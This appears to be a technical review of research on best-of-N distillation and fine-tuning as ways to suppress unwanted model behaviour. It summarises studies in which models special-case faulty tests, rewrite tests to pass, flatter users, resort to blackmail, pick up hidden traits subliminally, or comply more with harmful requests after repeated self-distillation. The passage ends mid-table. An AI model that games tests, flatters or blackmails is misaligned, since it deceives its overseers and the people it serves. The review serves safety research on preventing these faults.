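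These figures change considerably if the student doesn't fully match the selected responses. If the model starts out flattering 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of the responses selected in the first round are still flattering, so the student has only a small difference to learn from. If training lowers its rate to 96 per cent rather than 92, then 72 per cent of the responses selected in the second round are flattering, instead of 53 per cent.

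Sessa and colleagues tested repeated training rounds on news summaries, updating the reference model every 1,000 training steps. The reward soon stopped rising in single-round training with N of 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising over repeated rounds with N of 2 or 4. Both methods gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence, as the theory predicts.

Repeated SFT on selected responses can also work well without the more elaborate objectives. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT on mathematics. In each round, a model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems and was trained on the correct ones. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks rose from 23.6 to 52.3 per cent. The average reached 56.1 per cent when training included a limited correction for changes in the model since it generated the answers. Without the limit,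 the results were worse than with plain RAFT.

However, the model's responses rapidly became less varied, which limited later progress. With flattery, for example, eight comments on a poem could become near-copies of one another. If they all flatter, choosing the least flattering one does little to reduce flattery in further rounds.

Developers can limit how much repeated rounds of distillation change a model. *Faster WIND* (2024) treats repeated best-of-N distillation as a contest between two models and adds a KL penalty that keeps the winner close to a fixed reference model. STaR, an earlier method for training models to reason, retrains the original pretrained model on the newest responses each round, so changes to the weights don't accumulate directly, although the responses still reflect every earlier round.

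### When every candidate shows the behaviour

If all the sampled comments on a poem are flattering, a developer can drop the prompt from the training set, train on the least flattering comment, or try again with more samples or a different instruction.

**Dropping the prompt** keeps flagged responses out of the training set, but skews the set towards easy prompts. Suppose a chatbot flatters 10 per cent of the time on half the poems and 95 per cent of the time on the other half. With eight samples per poem, nearly every easy poem produces a clean comment, but only about a third of the hard ones do. The hard poems then make up a quarter of the training set instead of half. If the developer keeps every clean comment instead of one per poem, the hard poems' share falls to about 5 per cent.

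The same thing happens in mathematics. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a training set made by sampling answers and keeping the correct ones. More than half of the hardest problems were missing from it, and those that remained supplied only 10.5 per cent of the responses. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) traces this bias to drawing the same number of samples for every prompt.

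One solution is to draw more samples for hard prompts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with 2, 10 and 100 attempts for successive levels of difficulty. If a model flatters the writer in 95 per cent of its comments on a poem, 100 attempts would produce at least one comment without flattery more than 99 per cent of the time. But the detector is also more likely to miss at least one flattering comment among 100, so the responses gained through extra sampling need closer checking than the rest.

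*Aryabhata* (2025) describes a model for Indian engineering entrance exams. The developers sampled four answers per problem and began SFT with the problems the model always got right, then moved on to harder ones. They saved the problems it never got right for reinforcement learning.

**Keeping the least bad response**, as a subtracted penalty does, preserves the mix of prompts. In the example with two kinds of poem, about a third of the training responses would then be flattering, including two-thirds of the comments on hard poems. This may still help if the behaviour comes in degrees and the selected responses are noticeably milder. It makes little sense with a yes-or-no flag, because the selected response is then the flattering comment with the highest quality score, and SFT would train the model to reproduce it as faithfully as any clean response.

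**Resampling under a different instruction** can produce clean responses where the original prompt produces none. When a problem is too hard for the model, STaR includes the correct answer in the prompt so that the model can write the reasoning behind it. For feedback on a poem, the developer could ask the model for honest criticism, then train it on that criticism paired with the original prompt. This resembles recontextualization, but is needed only for prompts where normal sampling fails.

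Comments written this way may be very unlikely under the original prompt, so SFT has to change the model more. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that the SFT update contains a factor of one divided by the probability of the training text, which gives unlikely text extra weight. The paper proposes cancelling this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, to help the model generalize. If the unwanted habit is deeply ingrained, this could also weaken the training against it, because the honest words are the unlikely ones. Before training, the developer should also remove any traces of the instruction from the resampled comments, such as "since you asked for honest criticism".

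Dropping and resampling both mean that the student no longer learns to imitate the best-of-N distribution, so the formulas for the KL divergence and for repeated rounds no longer apply exactly. A developer should record which prompts had no clean candidate and separately test the trained model on similar prompts.

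## How selected responses can pass on the behaviour

Training on selected responses can leave the unwanted behaviour in place or make it more common, even if none of their answers show it. The detector scores only what it was designed to detect, while fine-tuning trains the model on the whole response, including its reasoning, its tone and any other patterns from the model that wrote it.

### Honest programs that taught cheating

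Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested selection and fine-tuning together. They used short Python problems that came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They built and used the training set as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten responses to each problem, each with some reasoning followed by a program. A system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong one. With this prompt, it hacked 28 per cent of the time.
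2. A judging model flagged the hacks. For each problem, the researchers kept one unflagged response at random, or dropped the problem if all ten responses were hacks.
3. They filtered the kept responses again and inspected them by hand, which left 146 examples.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

This is best-of-10 sampling with a yes-or-no reward and random tie-breaking. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers trained on the same responses but kept the system prompt, hacking became less common. This second result is a success for the method, and it is more relevant to most developers because best-of-N distillation normally uses the same prompt for sampling and training.

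The reasoning in the responses probably explains much of the increase. Half of the kept responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that one was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The response pointed out the error, mentioned that an added condition could get around it, and then gave the correct program. The system prompt's instruction led to such reasoning, but training on the responses without that prompt teaches the model to think about gaming the tests when nobody has suggested it, and it may then do so. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious than this example. In a random sample of ten responses, Azarbal judged two to be as suspicious as the worst examples, one borderline and seven innocent.

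The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses without the system prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which started with high rates. In every model, hacking was more common after training without the system prompt than after training with it.

Training on honest responses with the system prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt kept. A reader called this comparison misleading, because a model trained with the prompt can learn to hack only when instructed to. Training on hacks without the prompt produced the most hacking, so using honest responses did reduce it somewhat.

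### Objections to the experiment

Readers questioned whether the labels were perfect, since a language model had supplied them. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to check by hand. The researchers had searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", found two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

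Another reader suspected that the effect arose because filtering had removed the problems on which the model hacks most readily, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. The reader reasoned that, on the remaining problems, discussing a hack and then writing an honest program might be about as close to hacking as a response gets, so training on such responses would push the model towards hacking. The reader gave an 80 per cent chance that choosing one honest response per problem would at least halve the effect in other models. The researchers had already chosen responses this way. Sampling ten responses per problem keeps most of the difficult problems, since even a problem on which the model hacks 80 per cent of the time yields at least one honest response in 89 per cent of sets of ten.

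It is less clear whether the reasoning was the only cause. Training on the programs alone, or on reasoning rewritten by another model, would test this directly, and Azarbal agreed that both experiments would be valuable. In a later comment, Azarbal said the behaviour was probably passed on by both the suspicious reasoning and a subliminal trace of the system prompt, a statistical pattern that the model can learn from even though the text has no visible connection to hacking. Separating the two is difficult because much of the subliminal trace may be in the reasoning. Azarbal also predicted that halving the share of responses that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent in the other models.

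The starting rate of hacking seems to matter too. One reader suggested that a model that already hacks 90 per cent of the time has little to learn from reasoning about hacks and more to learn from responses that end honestly. The hacking rate fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which fits this suggestion. The same reader guessed that longer training would lower the rate in other models too.

The researchers confirmed the effect only on these coding tasks, and they think it is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. The effect is a risk mainly for developers who sample under a special prompt, perhaps to bring out the behaviour they want to select against, and then train under an ordinary one. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* proposes the opposite arrangement as a remedy.

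### Removing examples from the training data

Two 2026 studies tested whether filtering the fine-tuning data, without best-of-N sampling, could stop a model from acquiring a behaviour during SFT. This differs from the usual case, in which the base model already has the behaviour.

It makes sense to focus on SFT because most safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT, at least in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In an earlier experiment, Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of these models SFT but no reinforcement learning. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the released ones on tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals and reward hacking.

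Rosser and Lee studied filtering in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They began with a version that had completed mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on mathematics, code, reasoning and following instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the full SFT data. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more frequent, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, giving politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

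The researchers then ranked all the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. They tried a judging model, probes, comparisons of activations, and EK-FAC, which uses gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) to estimate each example's influence. They removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

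Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted filtering clearly reduced more than random removal did. For the others, removing the top 10 per cent of examples did no better than random removal, and removing 25 per cent made little difference. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model said it just as often after the top 10 per cent, fifty times as many examples, were removed. Rosser and Lee also tried deleting every bold marker from the training data instead of removing examples, and the model still used bold in as many answers as before.

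Before filtering the OLMo data, the researchers checked the same ranking methods on a behaviour with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7 per cent of the time. The table shows what happened when each method removed 6,000 examples.

| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
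|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judging model | 5,837 | 0% |

The judging model found nearly all the risky examples, and removing them eliminated the misalignment. The probe missed more than 1,400 of them, but filtering with it still removed most of the misalignment, so filtering doesn't always have to be perfect. Since the methods could find a narrow set of harmful examples when there was one, the broad behaviours in OLMo probably didn't depend on such a set.

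A further experiment supports this. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, including liberal answers and presenting both sides. The increase in refusal did not appear, but it returned when they added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data, which is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse more often.

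The study used a low-compute approximation of full SFT. Only 49 per cent of the fine-tuned model's responses were usable as answers from an assistant, compared with 98 per cent for the released OLMo model. Some apparent successes are therefore misleading. For example, filtering with a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

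### Replacing responses instead of dropping prompts

Google DeepMind studied three behaviours that Gemini shows after SFT, and compared dropping prompts with replacing the responses to them. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test, and expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the researchers used OLMo's original responses, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 was the teacher, the student's rates broadly followed the teacher's. Negative emotion depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher.

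Next, the researchers combined responses from the two sources. On 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. The table shows how the treatment of these prompts affected date confusion.

| Prompts with a date in either response | All other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Yes |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | No |
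| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern for the 540 prompts on which either response involved role-play. In both cases, changing the teacher on 5 to 10 per cent of the prompts removed the behaviour, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Replacing the responses to the date prompts gives the student direct examples of how to treat dates. If those prompts are dropped instead, the student has no such examples and may generalize from Gemini's other responses.

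Adding Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1 per cent of the training data, was also enough to increase blackmail again. OLMo itself may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. But this probably doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed less after training on OLMo's responses, because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often and was the least likely to take it when it noticed.

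Best-of-N sampling resembles the treatment in the second row of the table, because it keeps the prompt and replaces a bad response with a better one. However, the replacement normally comes from the same teacher as the rest of the training data, a case Google DeepMind did not test. Best-of-N may work almost as well as changing the teacher if the student mainly needs a good example for each kind of prompt, but it may work little better than dropping the prompt if the benefit comes from the other teacher's different habits. A filter that discards prompts with no clean candidate is closest to the third row.

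A developer could use another model's responses for only the most difficult prompts. In the poem example, if every candidate comment on a poem is flattering, the developer could use a comment from a less flattering chatbot instead. However, the results with Kimi and GLM suggest that the student may also learn the other model's unwanted behaviours.

### Mild traces, personas and earlier training

One explanation for these results is that the training data contains mild versions of the behaviour that the detector misses. The reasoning about tests in the coding experiment is a clear example. Similarly, a comment on a poem could contain real criticism but be mostly reassurance. This explanation works less well for OLMo. Coding problems offer little opportunity for political opinions, even mild ones, but training on them alone still produced liberal answers.

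Another possibility is that the behaviour was present before SFT. OLMo's mid-training data included conversations with an assistant, some from a collection that its developers later reused for SFT. A model at this stage often goes off topic, which can hide its behaviours. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers. Either change brought its behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's, and eliminated the difference for several behaviours. Bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings remained more common after SFT. When the researchers started from a version without mid-training, filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings.

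This can't be the whole explanation for Gemini, because the same pretrained model did not show date confusion or blackmail after training on OLMo's responses. In best-of-N distillation, however, the base model usually has the behaviour already, and removing bad examples does not train it to respond differently. The selected responses should therefore include plenty of clean responses to prompts that usually produce flattery, because these show the model what to do instead.

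A model may also learn a persona, a whole character that fits the responses in its training data. A student trained on Gemini's coding answers might learn to respond like Gemini in general, including on subjects missing from the data. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini resorts to blackmail partly because it tends to role-play, so a student that learns to role-play also becomes more likely to blackmail. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and OLMo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they consider mild evidence for this kind of explanation. But the three behaviours responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini" persona probably can't explain them all. The evidence also doesn't rule out ordinary generalization from mild examples.

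### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which a teacher instructed to love owls generated number sequences and a student fine-tuned on them developed the same preference. Filtering out references to the trait did not prevent this. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

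Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also makes it prefer owls. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the trait rarely transfers between them.

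In best-of-N distillation, the teacher and student are often the same model, so subliminal learning might seem especially likely. But if the prompt is also the same, the student already has any trait that the teacher has. Training on random samples of its own responses doesn't push it in any particular direction on average, because

average of the gradient of log P(y) = 0

where P(y) is the model's probability of response y, the average is over the model's own responses, and the gradient is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. Selection changes this by giving each response the weight w(y) = N × U^(N−1), the multiplier from earlier. To a first approximation, training on the winners then changes a trait in proportion to

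covariance of w(y) and s(y)

where s(y) is how much more likely y becomes when the weights move in the direction that strengthens the trait. If the trait makes the winning responses more likely, training on them strengthens the trait. A person reading the responses may or may not be able to see the connection.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for reinforcement learning and demonstrates it with a judging model that has a hidden preference. The student trained only on its own outputs, scored by the judge, and still acquired the preference. The preference could only have passed through the judge's ranking of each output against the student's other attempts. The researchers detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were built from other data or on another model. They did not test best-of-N sampling, but it also depends on ranking, so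 a judge built from the same base model as the student may carry an extra risk.

A more direct form of subliminal learning requires the teacher to have a trait that the student lacks. This difference can arise when a developer samples responses under a special prompt and then removes the prompt, as in the coding experiment. It can also arise when a developer uses responses from a partly trained model to fine-tune the pretrained model it came from, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1.

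The effect is fragile, so its practical importance is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The rank controls how many weights it adds. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

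The strength of subliminal learning also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the original model named wolves as its favourite animal 9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so 50 per cent of the time under the system prompt used in training, 20 per cent under a different one and 13 per cent under none. But earlier work had reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. Subliminal learning may therefore have contributed to the effect in the coding experiment, which was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the responses.

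A preference for owls is also much simpler than flattery or cheating. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies whose teachers like something can't show whether the student learns the preference or only the concept. The student may also learn something slightly different from the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that the student's preference for a related colour sometimes grew more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests only for the original behaviour could miss such a change.

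Visible reasoning and ordinary generalization are more likely than subliminal learning to explain most of the results in these studies, because they don't depend on a shared base model or a particular training method. Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning, because date confusion and blackmail transferred between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which don't share a starting point. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work that weakens this evidence. In that work, traits transferred between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, and Google DeepMind drew its prompts at random from a general training set.

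### When about 1 per cent of examples show cheating

The coding experiment used an unusually clean training set. By contrast, in the earlier example of a detector that misses a tenth of all flattery, 4.3 per cent of the selected responses still contain flattery. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that an even smaller share of bad examples can have a large effect if reinforcement learning follows. Like the two filtering studies, theirs did not use best-of-N sampling.

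The task is an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers could check exactly whether each solution was correct, but the training reward depended only on passing the test and on formatting.

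OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 responses, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed a filter. The filter accepted cheating answers as readily as correct ones, so about 1.2 per cent of the kept responses, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this set and then trained them by reinforcement learning.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the SFT stage, but several others did when it was included. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated immediately after SFT, so a test at that point would have given little warning, but both cheated more than 96 per cent of the time by the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

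SFT also seems to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. Cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the models wrote the expected answers into their programs. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 per cent in the original model to 38 per cent after both stages of training.

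To separate the effect of the share of bad examples from that of the amount of data, the researchers trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5, 10 or 20 per cent cheating. Cheating emerged more slowly with the 5 per cent set. In Qwen2.5-3B, that set led to a cheating rate that levelled off at about 19 per cent, compared with roughly 45 to 52 per cent for the other two. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three sets eventually led to a rate of about 80 per cent.

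When the researchers removed every cheating response before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78 per cent of problems correctly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Filtering probably worked better here than in the OLMo study because cheating was a specific action that could be identified exactly. However, the model also hadn't learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the contaminated SFT data. The experiment therefore shows that careful filtering can prevent a model from acquiring a behaviour, which is easier than removing one it already has.

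## Whether the behaviour stays away after training

To test whether training removes a behaviour, researchers need a model that reliably shows it. They often make one, called a model organism, by fine-tuning an ordinary model on examples of the behaviour. They then apply a remedy and measure how much of the behaviour remains. None of the studies below fine-tuned a model organism on best-of-N samples selected using a penalised reward, so each tests only part of the procedure.

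### Ordinary best-of-N on models with known faults

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used four kinds of model organism:

- The reward-hacking model had learned from low-stakes examples to exploit flaws in a task, for instance by hard-coding the answers to tests or choosing a lenient grader.
- The model with emergent misalignment had learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, and had begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.
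- The model with a spurious correlation had learned to judge restaurant reviews partly by whether they mentioned ambiance, a shortcut that gave wrong results in the test.
- The sycophantic model had learned to confirm users' answers to problems about greatest common divisors. The users were always right in training and always wrong in the test, but the model often confirmed their answers anyway.

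In one experiment, researchers used a public reward model to select among each organism's own responses, then fine-tuned on the selected ones. The reward had no penalty for any of the four faults, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero in the method. They ran the experiment 20 times per fault, with five random seeds for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they trained the same models on a single response to each prompt, with no scoring or selection.

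| Fault | Runs in which it fell, best-of-N then SFT | Average change in points | Runs in which it fell, SFT without selection | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

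The paper counts the remaining runs as increases, so best-of-N followed by SFT made sycophancy more common in 18 of 20 runs. That is very unlikely to be chance, although the average rise was small. The increase also fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models often give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, but that could easily be chance.

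Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell at least as much in the control, so choosing the highest-scoring responses probably didn't cause the improvement. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the prompts and style of the new training data. Selection may have contributed to the rise in sycophancy, but the control's model also always chose the most likely next token, while most of the paper's selection methods sampled at random.

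The researchers also ranked responses by other scores, such as the model's confidence in its own response, and measured how often each tenth of the ranking misbehaved. The rates usually differed by less than 10 percentage points. With differences this small, a larger N would barely change how often the selected responses misbehave.

The results also depended on the model's size and earlier training. With selection methods other than the external reward model, reward hacking fell in 58 per cent of runs on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but rose in all ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These larger runs used only one seed each, but they suggest that a success on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the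 version that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

A model could show less of one fault without becoming safer in general. After consistency training, the average score on StrongREJECT, which rates compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Harmful compliance after repeated rounds

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) produced a much larger rise in harmful compliance, starting from models that gave only safe responses to the training prompts. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra cue, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing the cue. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the next teacher. The method does not score or select responses,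 so these experiments tested repeated fine-tuning without best-of-N.

The cue was a harmless remark such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the training prompts were 20 harmful requests. Before training, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B refused or safely answered all 20. The researchers then trained both models on responses written by the teacher, with "Excellent" as the cue. Compliance on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. When the cue was an instruction not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

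The next table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench when some or all of the 20 training prompts were harmless. The researchers chose the harmless prompts in the last row by estimating which ones would push the model towards compliance. Harmless prompts chosen at random did not cause the problem by themselves.

| Harmful share of training prompts | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
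|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 75% | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 50% | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 25% | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| 0%, specially selected | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |

These figures are close to the worst case. After excluding models whose output had broken down, the researchers reported results from the stage of training at which compliance was highest on a set of validation questions. Each figure for a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts comes from a single trained model.

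Compliance fell slightly after plain SFT on the original safe answers, and it didn't rise when the original model remained the teacher throughout. The problem therefore seems to require a teacher that changes during training, as in expert iteration. Repeated rounds can compound a small accidental change as well as the effect of selection. The researchers suspect that the cue slightly alters the first few tokens of a response, because the trained model differed most from the original there.

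In expert iteration, a detector can reject harmful responses once they begin to appear, a safeguard that these experiments lacked. But a detector built only for flattery would probably miss them. Ordinary capability tests might not reveal them either, since the models' scores on mathematics and instruction following did not drop. A developer who repeats the cycle should run a broad safety test after each round. Drawing every round's samples from the original model would probably reduce the risk, but it would also lose the main benefit of repeating the cycle.

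### Faults that return in familiar contexts

A large drop in an unwanted behaviour on one set of test prompts may not extend to others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing or reversing emergent misalignment in models trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. None of the three used best-of-N sampling. The first mixed harmless examples into the training data, and the second fine-tuned the model on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected.

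The researchers asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then repeated them with a cue that resembled the training data. For most of the models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The third row of the table shows a variant of inoculation in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and its cue was a similar educational request.

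| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.4% |

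The last row is the most relevant to removing an existing fault, and there the remedy mostly worked. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o, trained only on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 65 per cent of the time in a coding context. After the remedy, the rate with the cue was still about ten times the rate without it.

The cue can also be non-technical. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

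Inoculation prompting produced cues that would be hard to guess. In one test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same answer format. The researchers then trained models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but they nearly always did with it. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, perhaps because the wording was similar.

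Best-of-N distillation usually trains a model on its own responses, which may reduce this problem. The researchers tested this by inoculating models while teaching them to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight open questions were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. In a similar experiment, training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

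A chatbot could learn to be honest about people's poems and still flatter them about their business plans. Recontextualization, like inoculation, changes the prompt during training, so a developer who uses it should test the model with the sampling prompt, with the training prompt and with neither.

### Suppression under further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting a fault, and this can bring the fault back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two model organisms. The first cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed one of the wrong answers. The second had been trained on insecure code and gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions.

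They compared five main methods of suppression:

- Plain SFT used good responses. For the cheating model, these were 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer.
- Prefix-SFT started with part of a bad response, added a sentence of correction, and trained the model on the correction and the good response that followed.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled several responses per prompt and favoured those that scored above the group's average.
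- PEARL extended GRPO by also starting some responses with part of a bad one, so that the model learned to recover from a bad start.
- Unlearning trained the model to make examples of the bad behaviour less likely, while preserving its normal answers.

None of these was best-of-N distillation. Plain SFT is the closest, but its good responses came from other models. GPT-5 supplied the reasoning for the multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied safe answers for the second organism.

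He and colleagues then trained the corrected models further, either on the data that had originally caused the fault or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. They measured cheating as the share of questions for which a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. The results below are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
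|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The model organism cheated 70.3 per cent of the time before suppression, and plain SFT removed most of this behaviour. SFT also restored accuracy on questions without hints to almost its original level. But the unrelated reasoning examples nearly doubled the remaining rate of cheating, even though they did not teach the model to cheat.

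The original GPT-OSS-20B followed the misleading hint 26.1 per cent of the time before any training to cheat. The SFT-corrected model still followed it much less often than that after training on the reasoning examples, and only moderately more often after training on 2,000 cheating examples. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, plain SFT was more durable than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples. He et al. attribute this to training data that directly targeted the hints.

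The researchers had no single trigger to target in the second organism, so they used 500 general safety questions. The table gives the share of harmful answers after suppression and after further training on insecure code. The GRPO and PEARL versions began with a short round of SFT. The last row shows the effect of the same insecure-code training on the original model, which had no fault to suppress.

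| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
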